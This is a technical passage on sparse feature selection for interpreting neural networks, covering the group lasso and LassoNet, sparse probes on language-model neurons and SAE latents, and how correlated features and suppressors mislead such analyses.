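where ûj is the first-stage group and ζ sets the overall strength. With γ = 2, which they used, an input whose first-stage group had length 0.01 pays 10,000 times the rate of an input whose group had length 1.

Proving that this works is harder for a network than for a regression because a network's weights are not unique. We can swap two hidden nodes, along with their connections, without changing the output. With tanh activations, we can also reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a node. If a node's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything, so an irrelevant input can have non-zero weights in a perfectly accurate network.

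The first proof covered one hidden layer of tanh nodes and assumed that the true network had no idle or duplicate nodes, which leaves only a finite number of equivalent weight settings. Dinh and Ho's *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed that restriction and extended the result to deep networks. It relies on the fact that setting an irrelevant input's weights to zero never harms an optimal network and always lowers the penalty. The theorem states that, with probability tending to one, every relevant input keeps a non-zero group and every irrelevant input gets an exactly zero one. Its main assumptions are:

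- The target equals a function that this network can compute, plus normal noise.
- The activation functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Tanh qualifies, but the popular ReLU function, which has a corner at zero, does not.
- The architecture stays fixed as the data grow, and all weights lie within a fixed range.
- The inputs have a continuous probability density that is positive throughout a bounded region.

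The theorem relies on the assumption about density instead of an irrepresentable condition. This assumption ensures that a large enough dataset will include every combination of inputs in the region, such as a high x1 with a low x2. Two analytic networks that agree on all such data must be the same function. The theorem therefore allows a correlation of 0.95, as well as the pattern in Example B, where x3 has some independent noise.

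The assumption rules out exact dependence among the inputs, because the data then miss most of the region. It therefore excludes an x2 that always equals x1, and the full set of neurons in a BERT layer. It also excludes inputs that are only on or off.

The theorem covers features that are nearly identical, but selecting the right one may take an enormous amount of data. If one network outputs x1 and another outputs x2, their outputs differ by x1 − x2, which has a variance of 0.10 when the features' correlation is 0.95 and 0.002 when it is 0.999. With noisy labels, telling the networks apart takes about 50 times as many observations at the higher correlation.

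The theorem does not give the sample size needed, and its rate depends on a number ν that measures how flat the error is around the best weights. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound on an irrelevant input's first-stage weights is (log n / n)^(1/(4(ν − 1))). With a million observations, this is 0.06 if ν is 2, the value for a well-behaved isolated optimum, but 0.50 if ν is 5. ν is unknown for most networks. The theorem also concerns the weights that minimise the penalised error, which gradient descent may not find.

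Newer theorems relax some of these limits or extend the method. *Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity* (2026) defines correct selection relative to a set of equivalent weight settings, and *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses group penalties to select inputs and learned dimensions together. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows consistency in a different way, but assumes an incoherence condition on the first-layer weights.

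### How well the two-stage method selects

For the deep-network paper, Dinh and Ho simulated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations each. The true network had three hidden layers of 20 nodes and used 10 of its 50 inputs. The two-stage method recovered exactly those 10 in 63 of the 100 data sets, and the group lasso alone never did. Apart from one failed run, the group lasso kept every relevant input along with some irrelevant ones. When the two-stage method made a mistake, it usually dropped a relevant input.

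They chose the penalties by test error, which is known to select irrelevant features in the linear case. The group lasso's poor results may therefore be partly due to the tuning.

They also used the Boston Housing data, which has 506 house prices and 13 predictors, and added 13 predictors of random noise. Across 100 versions of the noise, the group lasso separated the real predictors from the random ones poorly, and the two-stage method did much better. But the noise predictors were independent of the real ones, and the simulations in the earlier paper also drew all inputs independently. These tests show that the method can discard irrelevant inputs, but not that it can choose correctly between nearly identical ones.

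### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, tie each input to a single coefficient. Their network adds a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output:

f(x) = θ1·x1 + … + θp·xp + g(x),

where g is an ordinary network. Training minimises the error plus λ·(|θ1| + … + |θp|), under the constraint that every first-layer weight leaving input j has absolute value at most M·|θj|. When θj is zero, all those weights must be zero as well, so both paths close and the network cannot use the input.

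Setting M to zero removes g's access to the inputs and leaves the ordinary lasso, which fails in Example B as before. A larger M allows more non-linearity for the same linear coefficient. For example, if the target is the square of x1, the best linear coefficient is zero, but the network can use x1 only if θ1 is non-zero. With the default M = 10, a θ1 of 0.1 allows first-layer weights on x1 of up to 1, and g can learn to cancel the unwanted linear term.

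Training starts with all inputs and raises λ gradually, which produces networks with fewer and fewer inputs. This takes about as much computation as training one network. Starting with few inputs and adding more gave worse predictions.

Lemhadri and colleagues compared LassoNet with three other selection methods on six data sets. They used each method to choose 50 inputs, then trained a new network with one hidden layer to classify from those inputs alone.

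| Data set | Inputs available | Accuracy, all inputs | Accuracy, LassoNet's 50 | Accuracy, best other method's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 77 | 99.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 92.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Clothing images | 784 | 83.3% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Spoken letters | 617 | 95.3% | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Object images | 400 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Phone sensors | 561 | 85.3% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

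LassoNet came first or tied every time, but its largest lead was two percentage points. The comparison left out the group lasso and Dinh and Ho's method. It measured how well the chosen inputs predict, so a method that kept a different member of each correlated pair could have scored just as well.

On Boston Housing with 13 noise predictors added, LassoNet's test error was lowest with 13 inputs, 12 of them real. (Dinh and Ho, citing a 2019 version of the LassoNet paper, give its result as 11 real inputs and two noise inputs.) Lemhadri and colleagues note that LassoNet provides no measure of statistical significance and advise checking its selections by other means.

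### Ignored by this network, or irrelevant to the task

A zero group for x2 supports the claim that this trained network ignores x2. When inputs are correlated, the network can ignore x2 even if x2 is relevant to the task, but people easily misread a zero group as showing that x2 is irrelevant.

In the earlier wear example, only x2 affects the label. Suppose we train a linear network to predict wear from 25 readings, with a penalty strong enough to keep only one sensor. By a normal approximation, x1 has a larger sample covariance with wear than x2 does in about 21% of such data sets. The network then keeps x1 and sets all of x2's weights to exactly zero. It is the same as the network in Example A except for the size of its coefficient, and it does not use the only sensor that affects wear. Training again on 25 new readings would probably select x2 instead, and the zero weights on x1 would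 show just as conclusively that the new network does not use x1.

Selections also vary when the data stay the same, because training a non-linear network is partly random. Dinh and Ho ran their method 100 times on a survey in which 170 people rated 54 statements about their marriages. Five statements appeared in more than 75 of the selections, and every other statement appeared in fewer than 50. A network given only those five predicted divorce with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for a network given all 54. Those five are therefore enough for prediction, but many of the statements overlap, so the other 49 may carry the same information.

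Saha and Pal (2023), in *Group-Feature (Sensor) Selection With Controlled Redundancy Using Neural Networks*, report larger changes in gene data from 72 leukaemia patients. They trained ten times on different random 80% samples. The networks kept 299 of 5,147 genes on average, but 704 different genes appeared at least once. Ten random draws of that size would cover about 2,300 genes, so the selections were far from random, yet a typical gene on the combined list appeared in only about four of the ten runs. (They dropped groups shorter than a tenth of the longest one, so these are not exact zeros.)

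Their method discourages redundancy by penalising each input in proportion to the sum of its squared correlations with the others. In Example B, x3 would be penalised at twice the rate of x1 or x2, which is enough for a linear network to drop it. But this preference against redundant inputs can be wrong. If the target were x3 itself, the penalty would lead the network to include x1 and x2, which the ordinary lasso would correctly leave out.

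### Language models trained with sparse weights

None of this can be applied to an already trained language model. Its weights are almost all non-zero, and retraining it with a penalty would produce a different model, which might use different features. Its inputs are also words in varying positions rather than a fixed list of measurements, some of which could be dropped.

However, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new language models on Python code with sparse connections throughout. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. To find the part of a model responsible for a task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it. These sets, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many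 connections as circuits from ordinary models with similar overall performance.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The zeros rule out any other direct connections, but they don't show which of the 41 matter for this task.

Many surviving weights matter very little for any task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single weights and found effects on prediction error ranging from above 0.001 to below 0.000001. They could not distinguish the smallest effects from measurement noise. They also looked for a short description of when each weight matters and tested it on new text. They found reliable descriptions for about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights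 in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

Correlation also causes errors when researchers pick a circuit out of a sparse model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, studied sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first. Every sentence used to find the circuit had one male and one female name, so the second name predicted the answer just as well as the first. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that performed well. Many of those circuits nearly always chose the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. These circuits used a rule that worked on the search sentences but was not the one the full model followed.

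*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits neuron activity instead of connections. In each layer of its small model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons produce any output. The others contribute exactly zero, but only for that input, and any one of them would join the eight if its activation were raised enough.

Computation is the main obstacle to larger sparse models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult.

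Gao and colleagues also tried to study existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. This intervention is evidence that the ordinary model uses a similar representation. The zeros are in the sparse model, so they cannot show that the ordinary model ignores anything.

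## Fitting a sparse probe to a network's activations

Few weights in an ordinary language model are zero, so researchers can rarely use zero weights to rule features out. Instead, they usually look for the model's features by fitting a sparse probe to its activations. They build a set of contrasting examples, choose a layer and a position in the text, standardise the activations, split the data, select a few features, then refit the probe and evaluate it. Correlation can mislead them at every step, and their own choices create some of it.

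### Building contrasting examples

A probe needs examples that have the property and examples that lack it. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a probe for politicians. Suppose a layer has one neuron for politicians, one for political content and one for people:

| Example | Politician neuron | Political neuron | Person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a politician | on | on | on |
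| Name of another person | off | off | on |
| "The Democratic Party" | off | on | off |
| Unrelated word | off | off | off |

If the data contain only names, the politician neuron and the political neuron have identical activations. If the data contain politicians' names and random words, few of the random words name other people, so the person neuron is nearly identical to the politician neuron. No penalty can separate identical columns. Including all four kinds of example makes the columns differ, but researchers can include only the alternatives they think of.

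Real probes have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. On a wider sample of text, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. With probes for types of athlete, they found neurons that respond to a sport in general, although the ice hockey neuron seems to respond to Canada instead.

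Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar shortcuts in public datasets. In one dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A single SAE latent that responds mostly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Another latent distinguished categories of news story with an AUC of 0.99, apparently from the length of the text.

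### Choosing a layer and a position

A language model has separate activations at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes at every layer and reported the best. Kantamneni and colleagues compared layers first and chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A probe works best at the layer where the property is easiest to read, which may be well after the layer where the network computed it, because later layers carry much of the same information forward.

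Researchers usually probe for a property of one word using the activations at that word. Gurnee and colleagues used the activations at people's surnames rather than their first names because first names correlate with gender. For a property of a whole text, they averaged the activations over all its tokens, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used those at the last token.

Averaging activations over each text can create correlation between neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to French nouns and another to French verbs, half of the texts are French, and each French text is 20% nouns and 15% verbs. The two neurons are never active on the same token, and their correlation across tokens is about −0.1. But their averages are both high for French texts and zero for the others, so the correlation between the averages is close to 1. A probe on the averages can't distinguish a French-noun neuron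 from a French-verb neuron or a neuron for French in general. Gurnee and colleagues checked their French neuron by recording its activation on every token.

### Standardising and splitting

Penalties apply to coefficients, and a feature with a larger scale needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect. If the second sensor's readings in Example A are in units that give them a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the penalty for the same contribution is halved. With exact data and λ1 = 0.2, the lasso then selects x2 alone, even though the network outputs x1. The lasso includes x2 whenever its standard deviation is more than about 5% above the first sensor's. Ranking features by the raw difference between their class averages also favours features with a large scale.

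Standardising removes this advantage, but it also weakens the penalty's effect on SAE latents, because they are nearly always zero. A latent that is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.03. After standardising, its value when active is about 32, so a tiny coefficient can change the prediction with little penalty. Standardising and not standardising can both be reasonable, but the choice changes which latents the probe selects, so a paper should state it.

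The researcher then splits the data into a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score. Related examples belong in the same set, because otherwise a neuron that recognises one particular document or person can appear to detect the property. Gurnee and colleagues allowed each name at most three times in a dataset for a similar reason. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes removing duplicate texts, including test texts that also appear in the training data.

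The researcher should calculate the means and standard deviations, and select the neurons, using only the training set. With 100 examples and 10,000 neurons of pure noise, the best neuron will have a correlation of almost 0.4 with the label by chance. If the researcher selects that neuron before splitting the data, it will seem to predict the test labels too.

### Selecting the features

The simplest methods score each feature separately and keep the k features with the highest scores. The score may be the difference between the feature's class averages or its mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Other methods fit all the features together and keep those with the largest coefficients. Exact methods search for the set of k features that gives the best fit.

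These methods can disagree even on perfect data. We can see this by fitting a surrogate with one or two features to the network in Example B, which outputs x1 + x2. The separate scores below are each feature's covariance with the output, which is 4/3 for x3 and 1 for x1 and x2. The second method fits all three features without a penalty, then repeatedly drops the feature with the smallest coefficient and refits.

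| Method | Best two features | Variance explained | Best single feature | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | x3, and x1 or x2 | 90% | x3 | 89% |
| Dropping the smallest coefficient | x1 and x2 | 100% | x1 or x2 | 50% |
| Exact search | x1 and x2 | 100% | x3 | 89% |

With two features allowed, exact search selects the right pair, but scoring each feature separately does not. With one feature allowed, exact search selects x3 because it is the most predictive single feature, even though the network ignores it. Dropping coefficients is a cruder method and gives a much worse fit, but it selects a feature the network uses.

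### Refitting and evaluating

Researchers usually refit the probe on the selected features, often with a weaker penalty or none, because the selection penalty shrinks their coefficients. For yes/no labels, the probe is normally a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum of features into a probability.

A probe's errors help show how a selected neuron's responses differ from the labelled category. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. In Gurnee and colleagues' largest model, a neuron selected for passive verbs had high recall and low precision, and it also responded to neighbouring prepositions. A neuron selected for verbs had high precision and low recall, and it did not respond to passive verbs.

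A probe's accuracy can rise with k for different reasons. The model may represent one concept through several neurons that each respond to many things, or the concept may combine several narrower ones. A probe for athletes, for example, may need one neuron for each sport.

A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising words. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* with a control task that gives each distinct word a fixed random label. A linear probe on all 9,984 BERT neurons tagged parts of speech with 96.0% accuracy, but it also reached about 82% on the random labels. With only the 400 highest-ranked neurons, the figures were 95.9% and about 64%. Limiting the number of neurons therefore reduced memorisation considerably, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses those 400.

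### Ranking neurons by elastic-net weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed the ranking method that Durrani and colleagues later applied to BERT. They studied recurrent networks, an older design than BERT's, trained for translation or for predicting the next word. They recorded the activations of about 2,000 neurons on 20,000 sentences and fitted a classifier for properties such as part of speech. With θ for the classifier's weights, it minimises

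−Σ log P(correct label) + λ1·Σ|θ| + λ2·Σθ².

The first sum runs over the words in the data, and the other two run over all the weights. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net over the lasso because they expected some properties to be encoded in single neurons and others in correlated groups, and they did not want to keep only one neuron from a group.

The ranking works as follows:

1. For each label, such as "noun", sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.
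2. Take the top neurons that together hold a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight.
3. Pool these neurons over all the labels and put them at the head of the list.
4. Raise the percentage, add any neurons that are new, and repeat until the list includes every neuron.

To set the penalties, they tried 81 combinations on English part-of-speech tagging and looked for one that kept the accuracy of the unpenalised classifier. The table shows some of the results.

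| | λ2 = 0 | λ2 = 10⁻⁵ | λ2 = 10⁻³ | λ2 = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ1 = 0 | 94.01% | 94.01% | 93.71% | 91.28% |
| λ1 = 10⁻⁵ | 93.41% | 93.40% | 93.09% | 90.99% |
| λ1 = 10⁻⁴ | 90.87% | 90.87% | 90.66% | 89.01% |
| λ1 = 10⁻³ | 82.80% | 82.80% | 82.71% | 81.80% |

They chose 10⁻⁵ for both penalties and used it in all their experiments.

#### Does so small a penalty group anything?

At these settings, λ1 lowers accuracy by about 0.6 points and λ2 has almost no effect on it. The accuracy figures alone can't show whether λ2 groups correlated neurons, because sharing weight between near-duplicates hardly affects accuracy. Applying the same λ2 to Example A gives coefficients of 0.9998 and 0.0002, which is essentially no grouping. The sensors would need a correlation of about 0.99998 for this penalty to halve the gap between the two coefficients. This calculation uses the average error, although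 the formula sums the errors over all words, because penalties this small could not have reduced accuracy so much unless the software averaged the errors.

A classifier could show more grouping than a regression. When a logistic regression is confident about most words, changing its weights slightly has little effect on the error, so a weak penalty has more influence. Suppose the neurons' activations have a variance of 0.1 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.01, where p is the predicted probability of the label. The correlation needed to halve the gap is then roughly 0.98. So the penalty may have grouped near-duplicates for some labels, but probably not the moderately correlated neurons that make up most of BERT's clusters. Dalvi and colleagues don't report a comparison of the rankings with λ2 at 10⁻⁵ and at zero, which would have tested this directly.

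Stopping training early can group neurons even without a penalty. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent on Example A learns the sum of the two coefficients quickly and their difference slowly. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the coefficients are about 0.70 and 0.30. Durrani and colleagues stopped after ten passes through the data. They used a different version of gradient descent, so these numbers wouldn't apply to their probes, but some of the grouping in such probes may come from the training schedule.

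Grouping would also lower the rank of correlated neurons, because the squared penalty spreads weight across them. If ten near-copies of a neuron share a total weight of 0.9 equally, each has a weight of 0.09 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.10. The penalty keeps the correlated neurons in the classifier, but a researcher who reads only the top of the list could miss the whole group.

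#### What the ranking measures

Dalvi and colleagues checked the ranking in two ways. They set all but the top or bottom neurons to zero in the test data, without changing the classifier, and they also trained new classifiers on the top or bottom neurons alone. These are the results for English part-of-speech tagging with the translation model, where all the neurons together gave 93.5%:

| Neurons kept | Others set to zero | New classifier |
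|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The first test makes the bottom neurons look almost useless, but they have small weights by construction, so the old classifier could hardly have used them. A new classifier on the same bottom 10% reaches 80.6%. They carry much of the information, and the original classifier gave them little weight because other neurons already supplied it. (Giving each word its most common tag reaches 91.6% without a neural network, so much of this accuracy may come from recognising words.)

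They also set neurons in the translation model itself to zero and measured translation quality. Quality fell less when they removed neurons in order of their part-of-speech ranking than when they ranked neurons by how closely each one matched a neuron in a separately trained model. The best neurons for tagging parts of speech were therefore not the ones that mattered most for translation.

Durrani and colleagues found choosing the penalties by hand "cumbersome and error-prone" and replaced it with a score:

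0.5 × (accuracy with top neurons − accuracy with bottom neurons) − 0.5 × (accuracy lost to the penalties).

The first two accuracies come from keeping the top or bottom 20% of neurons and setting the rest to zero. The score therefore rewards penalties that concentrate weight in few neurons. It does not reward keeping correlated neurons together, which was the original reason for using the elastic net.

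### Limiting the probe to k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues directly limited the number of neurons each probe could use. They studied seven language models from the openly available Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their probes covered more than 100 properties in ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people.

The paper proposes two ways to choose the neurons. One of them, adaptive thresholding, fits a logistic regression with elastic-net penalties to a large set of neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, refits on those, and repeats until one neuron remains. In the paper's study of model size, the number of neurons kept, k, fell from 256 to 1. Refitting matters when features are correlated, because a neuron's coefficient can grow once near-duplicate neurons are removed.

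Optimal sparse probing instead searches for the best set of k neurons for a linear classifier with a squared penalty. The algorithm keeps a lower bound on the error of any such set and raises it until it reaches the error of the best set found so far. This proves that no other set of k neurons fits the training data better. It does not show how close the second-best set came, which we would need to know when neurons are correlated.

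The proof also covers only the neurons that enter the search. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference between class averages, and only the top 50 for the exact method, with a limit of one minute per search. Averaged over models and properties, the best layer gave these F1 scores:

| Method | One neuron | Eight neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
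| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference between class averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Coefficients of a penalised logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 s |

The more expensive methods gain at most about 1.6 points over the simple one. Even eight random neurons do fairly well, so the information is widely spread. (Similar scores don't imply similar neurons, and the next section compares the selections themselves.)

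#### Switching off the selected neurons

The probes found single neurons that responded almost only to French text. To test whether the models used them, Gurnee and colleagues set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how well the model predicted text. The prediction error on French text rose by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. The error on other languages barely changed.

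The 8% result is good evidence that the small model uses its French neuron. The 0.2% result is harder to interpret, because the large model may rely very little on its own French neuron, or other neurons may compensate for its loss. The probe would select the neuron in either case.

Probes found neurons for facts about people (gender, occupation and whether the person is alive), but switching off individual neurons barely affected the models' answers to questions about those facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the models may have computed the fact earlier, with these neurons only responding to it, or that other neurons compensated for the one switched off.

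They also warn that a search for the sparsest classifier may leave out important neurons that are redundant in the dataset. They suggest removing the selected neurons from the candidates and searching again. In Example A with exact data, the first round selects x1 and the second selects x2, which explains 90% of the output's variance. Repeating the search therefore makes us less likely to miss a used feature, but it also adds unused ones, and the fit alone doesn't show which features are used.

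### Probing the latents of a sparse autoencoder

Each SAE latent is meant to represent a single concept, which might make latents better candidates than neurons for a sparse probe. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that, if so, probes on latents should do especially well when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. They assembled 113 yes/no classification datasets on subjects ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page, and recorded activations from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

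For each dataset, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose class averages differed most and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to them. They compared it with five methods that used the original activations: logistic regression with a squared penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Trying many methods and reporting whichever does best on the test set would exaggerate the benefit of SAEs. They therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores of the two choices. They call this the "quiver of arrows".

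With plenty of balanced data, the validation data chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also tried:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** positive examples making up 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped. The validation labels were wrong too, so here they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression directly.
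- **Shifted inputs:** eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The results on Llama were similar for the first three, and the researchers did not repeat the fourth.

A latent can score well on one dataset and still be narrower than its description. One latent described as responding to living rooms identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The English test didn't detect this problem because the concept and the English words for it were perfectly correlated in that data.

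Earlier work at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this approach on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes outperformed the competing methods on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%, but this fell to 8.7% once the competing methods could also combine information from several tokens.

Predictive accuracy is an indirect test of SAEs, as the paper acknowledges. A probe on 16 latents could predict worse than a dense probe and still identify the right concepts. But the results weaken the argument that the selected latents must match the model's concepts because they predict so well.

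#### Later studies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same gap in simulated data, where the labels are exact, so labelling mistakes can't fully explain it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an extreme case from physics. A linear probe on the full activations predicted errors in estimating a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's checks for that property.

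High scores for single latents can also be misleading, because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some of their main components at random starting values. The best single latents in the partly random SAEs predicted concepts about as well as the best ones in the trained SAEs.

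The choice of penalty often makes no visible difference to accuracy. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used a lasso penalty for latents and a squared penalty for raw activations, and reports that changing the penalty type made no difference to performance. The two penalties can still give very different lists of features, as they do in Example A, so accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them.

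According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the standard SAE benchmark first used five datasets for sparse probing and later added a version with all 113. That version chooses its lasso penalty by cross-validation, which is suitable for measuring prediction but tends to let in irrelevant features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead fixes the number of latents at 1, 20 or 100, selects them by mutual information, refits the classifier, and averages accuracy over five SAEs trained from different random starts. Averaging makes the accuracy figure more reliable, but the figure could stay the same even if every SAE supplied different concepts.

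### Why weights mislead even in a good probe

A probe can select the wrong member of a correlated set. It can also give a large weight to a neuron that is unrelated to the label, even when it has perfect accuracy and the best possible weights.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made this point about brain recordings. Suppose one neuron responds both to French and to long sentences, and a second responds only to long sentences:

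x1 = signal + noise
x2 = the same noise

Here the signal is how French the text is, and the noise is sentence length, which is independent of it. Both have variance 1. The first neuron's activation, x1, is the signal plus the noise, and the second's, x2, is only the noise. Used alone, x1 explains 50% of the variance in the signal and x2 explains none. Together they explain all of it, because x1 − x2 equals the signal. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), so the second neuron's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second neuron carries no information about French on its own.

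A feature like x2 is called a suppressor because it improves the prediction by cancelling unwanted variation in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts the effect of age.

The probe designs above differ in whether they can select a suppressor such as x2. Selecting neurons by the difference between class averages excludes x2, because its average is the same for French and other text. This selection happens before the classifier is fitted, so the final probe can use only x1 and explains 50% of the variance. A lasso or elastic net fitted to all the neurons can include x2. With λ1 = 0.1 and no rescaling, the lasso's weights are 0.8 on x1 and −0.7 on x2. Dalvi and colleagues' method could therefore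 rank a sentence-length neuron near the top of its list of "French neurons".

Whether the network uses x2 is a separate question. If its next layer computes x1 − x2, then changing x2 while holding x1 fixed changes the output, so the network uses x2 by the definition in the first section. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think such cases make the phrase "using a feature" questionable, because the output is statistically independent of x2. Lengthening the sentence raises both neurons equally and leaves the output unchanged. The disagreement is about which intervention matters. Changing x2 alone shows what the network computes, while changing the sentence's length shows whether length affects the network's answers.

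### Converting weights to activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed converting a probe's weights into an activation pattern, which describes how each feature varies with the probe's output. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used the conversion to find which brain areas contributed to decoding speech. For a probe with one output, it is

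pattern = (covariance matrix of the features × weights) / variance of the probe's output.

Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives each feature's covariance with the probe's output. Dividing each covariance by the output's variance gives the slope from regressing that feature on the output. In the French example, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1), or (1, 0). The output has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first neuron varies with French.

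The conversion measures something different from the weights, and it can be worse than them for finding the features a network uses. The table shows the results of the conversion for the French probe and for surrogates that exactly reproduce the networks in Examples A and B.

| Case | Weights | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| French probe | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Example A | (1, 0) | (1, 0.95) |
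| Example B | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.67) |

In Example A, the pattern gives the unused sensor nearly the same value as the used one. In Example B, the unused x3 gets the highest value. Both patterns correctly describe how the features vary with the output, but here it is the weights that identify the used features. They do so only because these surrogates fit the networks exactly and include every input.

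Patterns also aren't sparse. The pattern for a five-neuron probe includes every neuron in the layer that correlates with the probe's output, which may be thousands. Calculating the pattern for only the five selected neurons keeps the list short but leaves out any near-duplicates that the penalty removed. The full pattern is more useful for finding everything that carries the information.

Flaws in the probe also carry over to the pattern. If a probe for AI-written text relies on final full stops, the conversion will highlight neurons that vary with full stops, whether or not those neurons are related to who wrote the text. The conversion also uses covariances, so it can miss non-linear relations. For example, a neuron that responds equally to very high and very low values of the output may get a pattern value of zero.

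## Testing whether the selection is stable and limiting false selections

Fitting the probe on a slightly different set of sentences might select different neurons. One check is to refit the probe on different parts of the data and see which neurons it keeps selecting. Stability selection is a formal version of this check that bounds false selections. Knockoffs, a newer method, limit false selections by comparing each feature with an artificial copy of itself.

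### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the following procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Fit the lasso, or any other selection method, to that half and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the features whose selection frequency reaches a cut-off t, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Let p be the number of candidates and k the average number that one fit selects. Under two assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant features in the final list is at most

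k² / ((2t − 1)·p).

For example, if each fit selects 89 of BERT's 9,984 neurons and the cut-off is 0.9, the procedure makes at most one false selection on average.

The square comes from treating the half-samples as pairs that each split the data in two. A feature selected in at least a share t of the half-samples must be selected in both halves of at least a share 2t − 1 of the pairs. If an irrelevant feature's chance of being selected from one half is at most k/p, its chance of being selected from both is at most (k/p)². Its chance of reaching the cut-off t is then at most (k/p)²/(2t − 1), and summing over at most p irrelevant features gives the bound.

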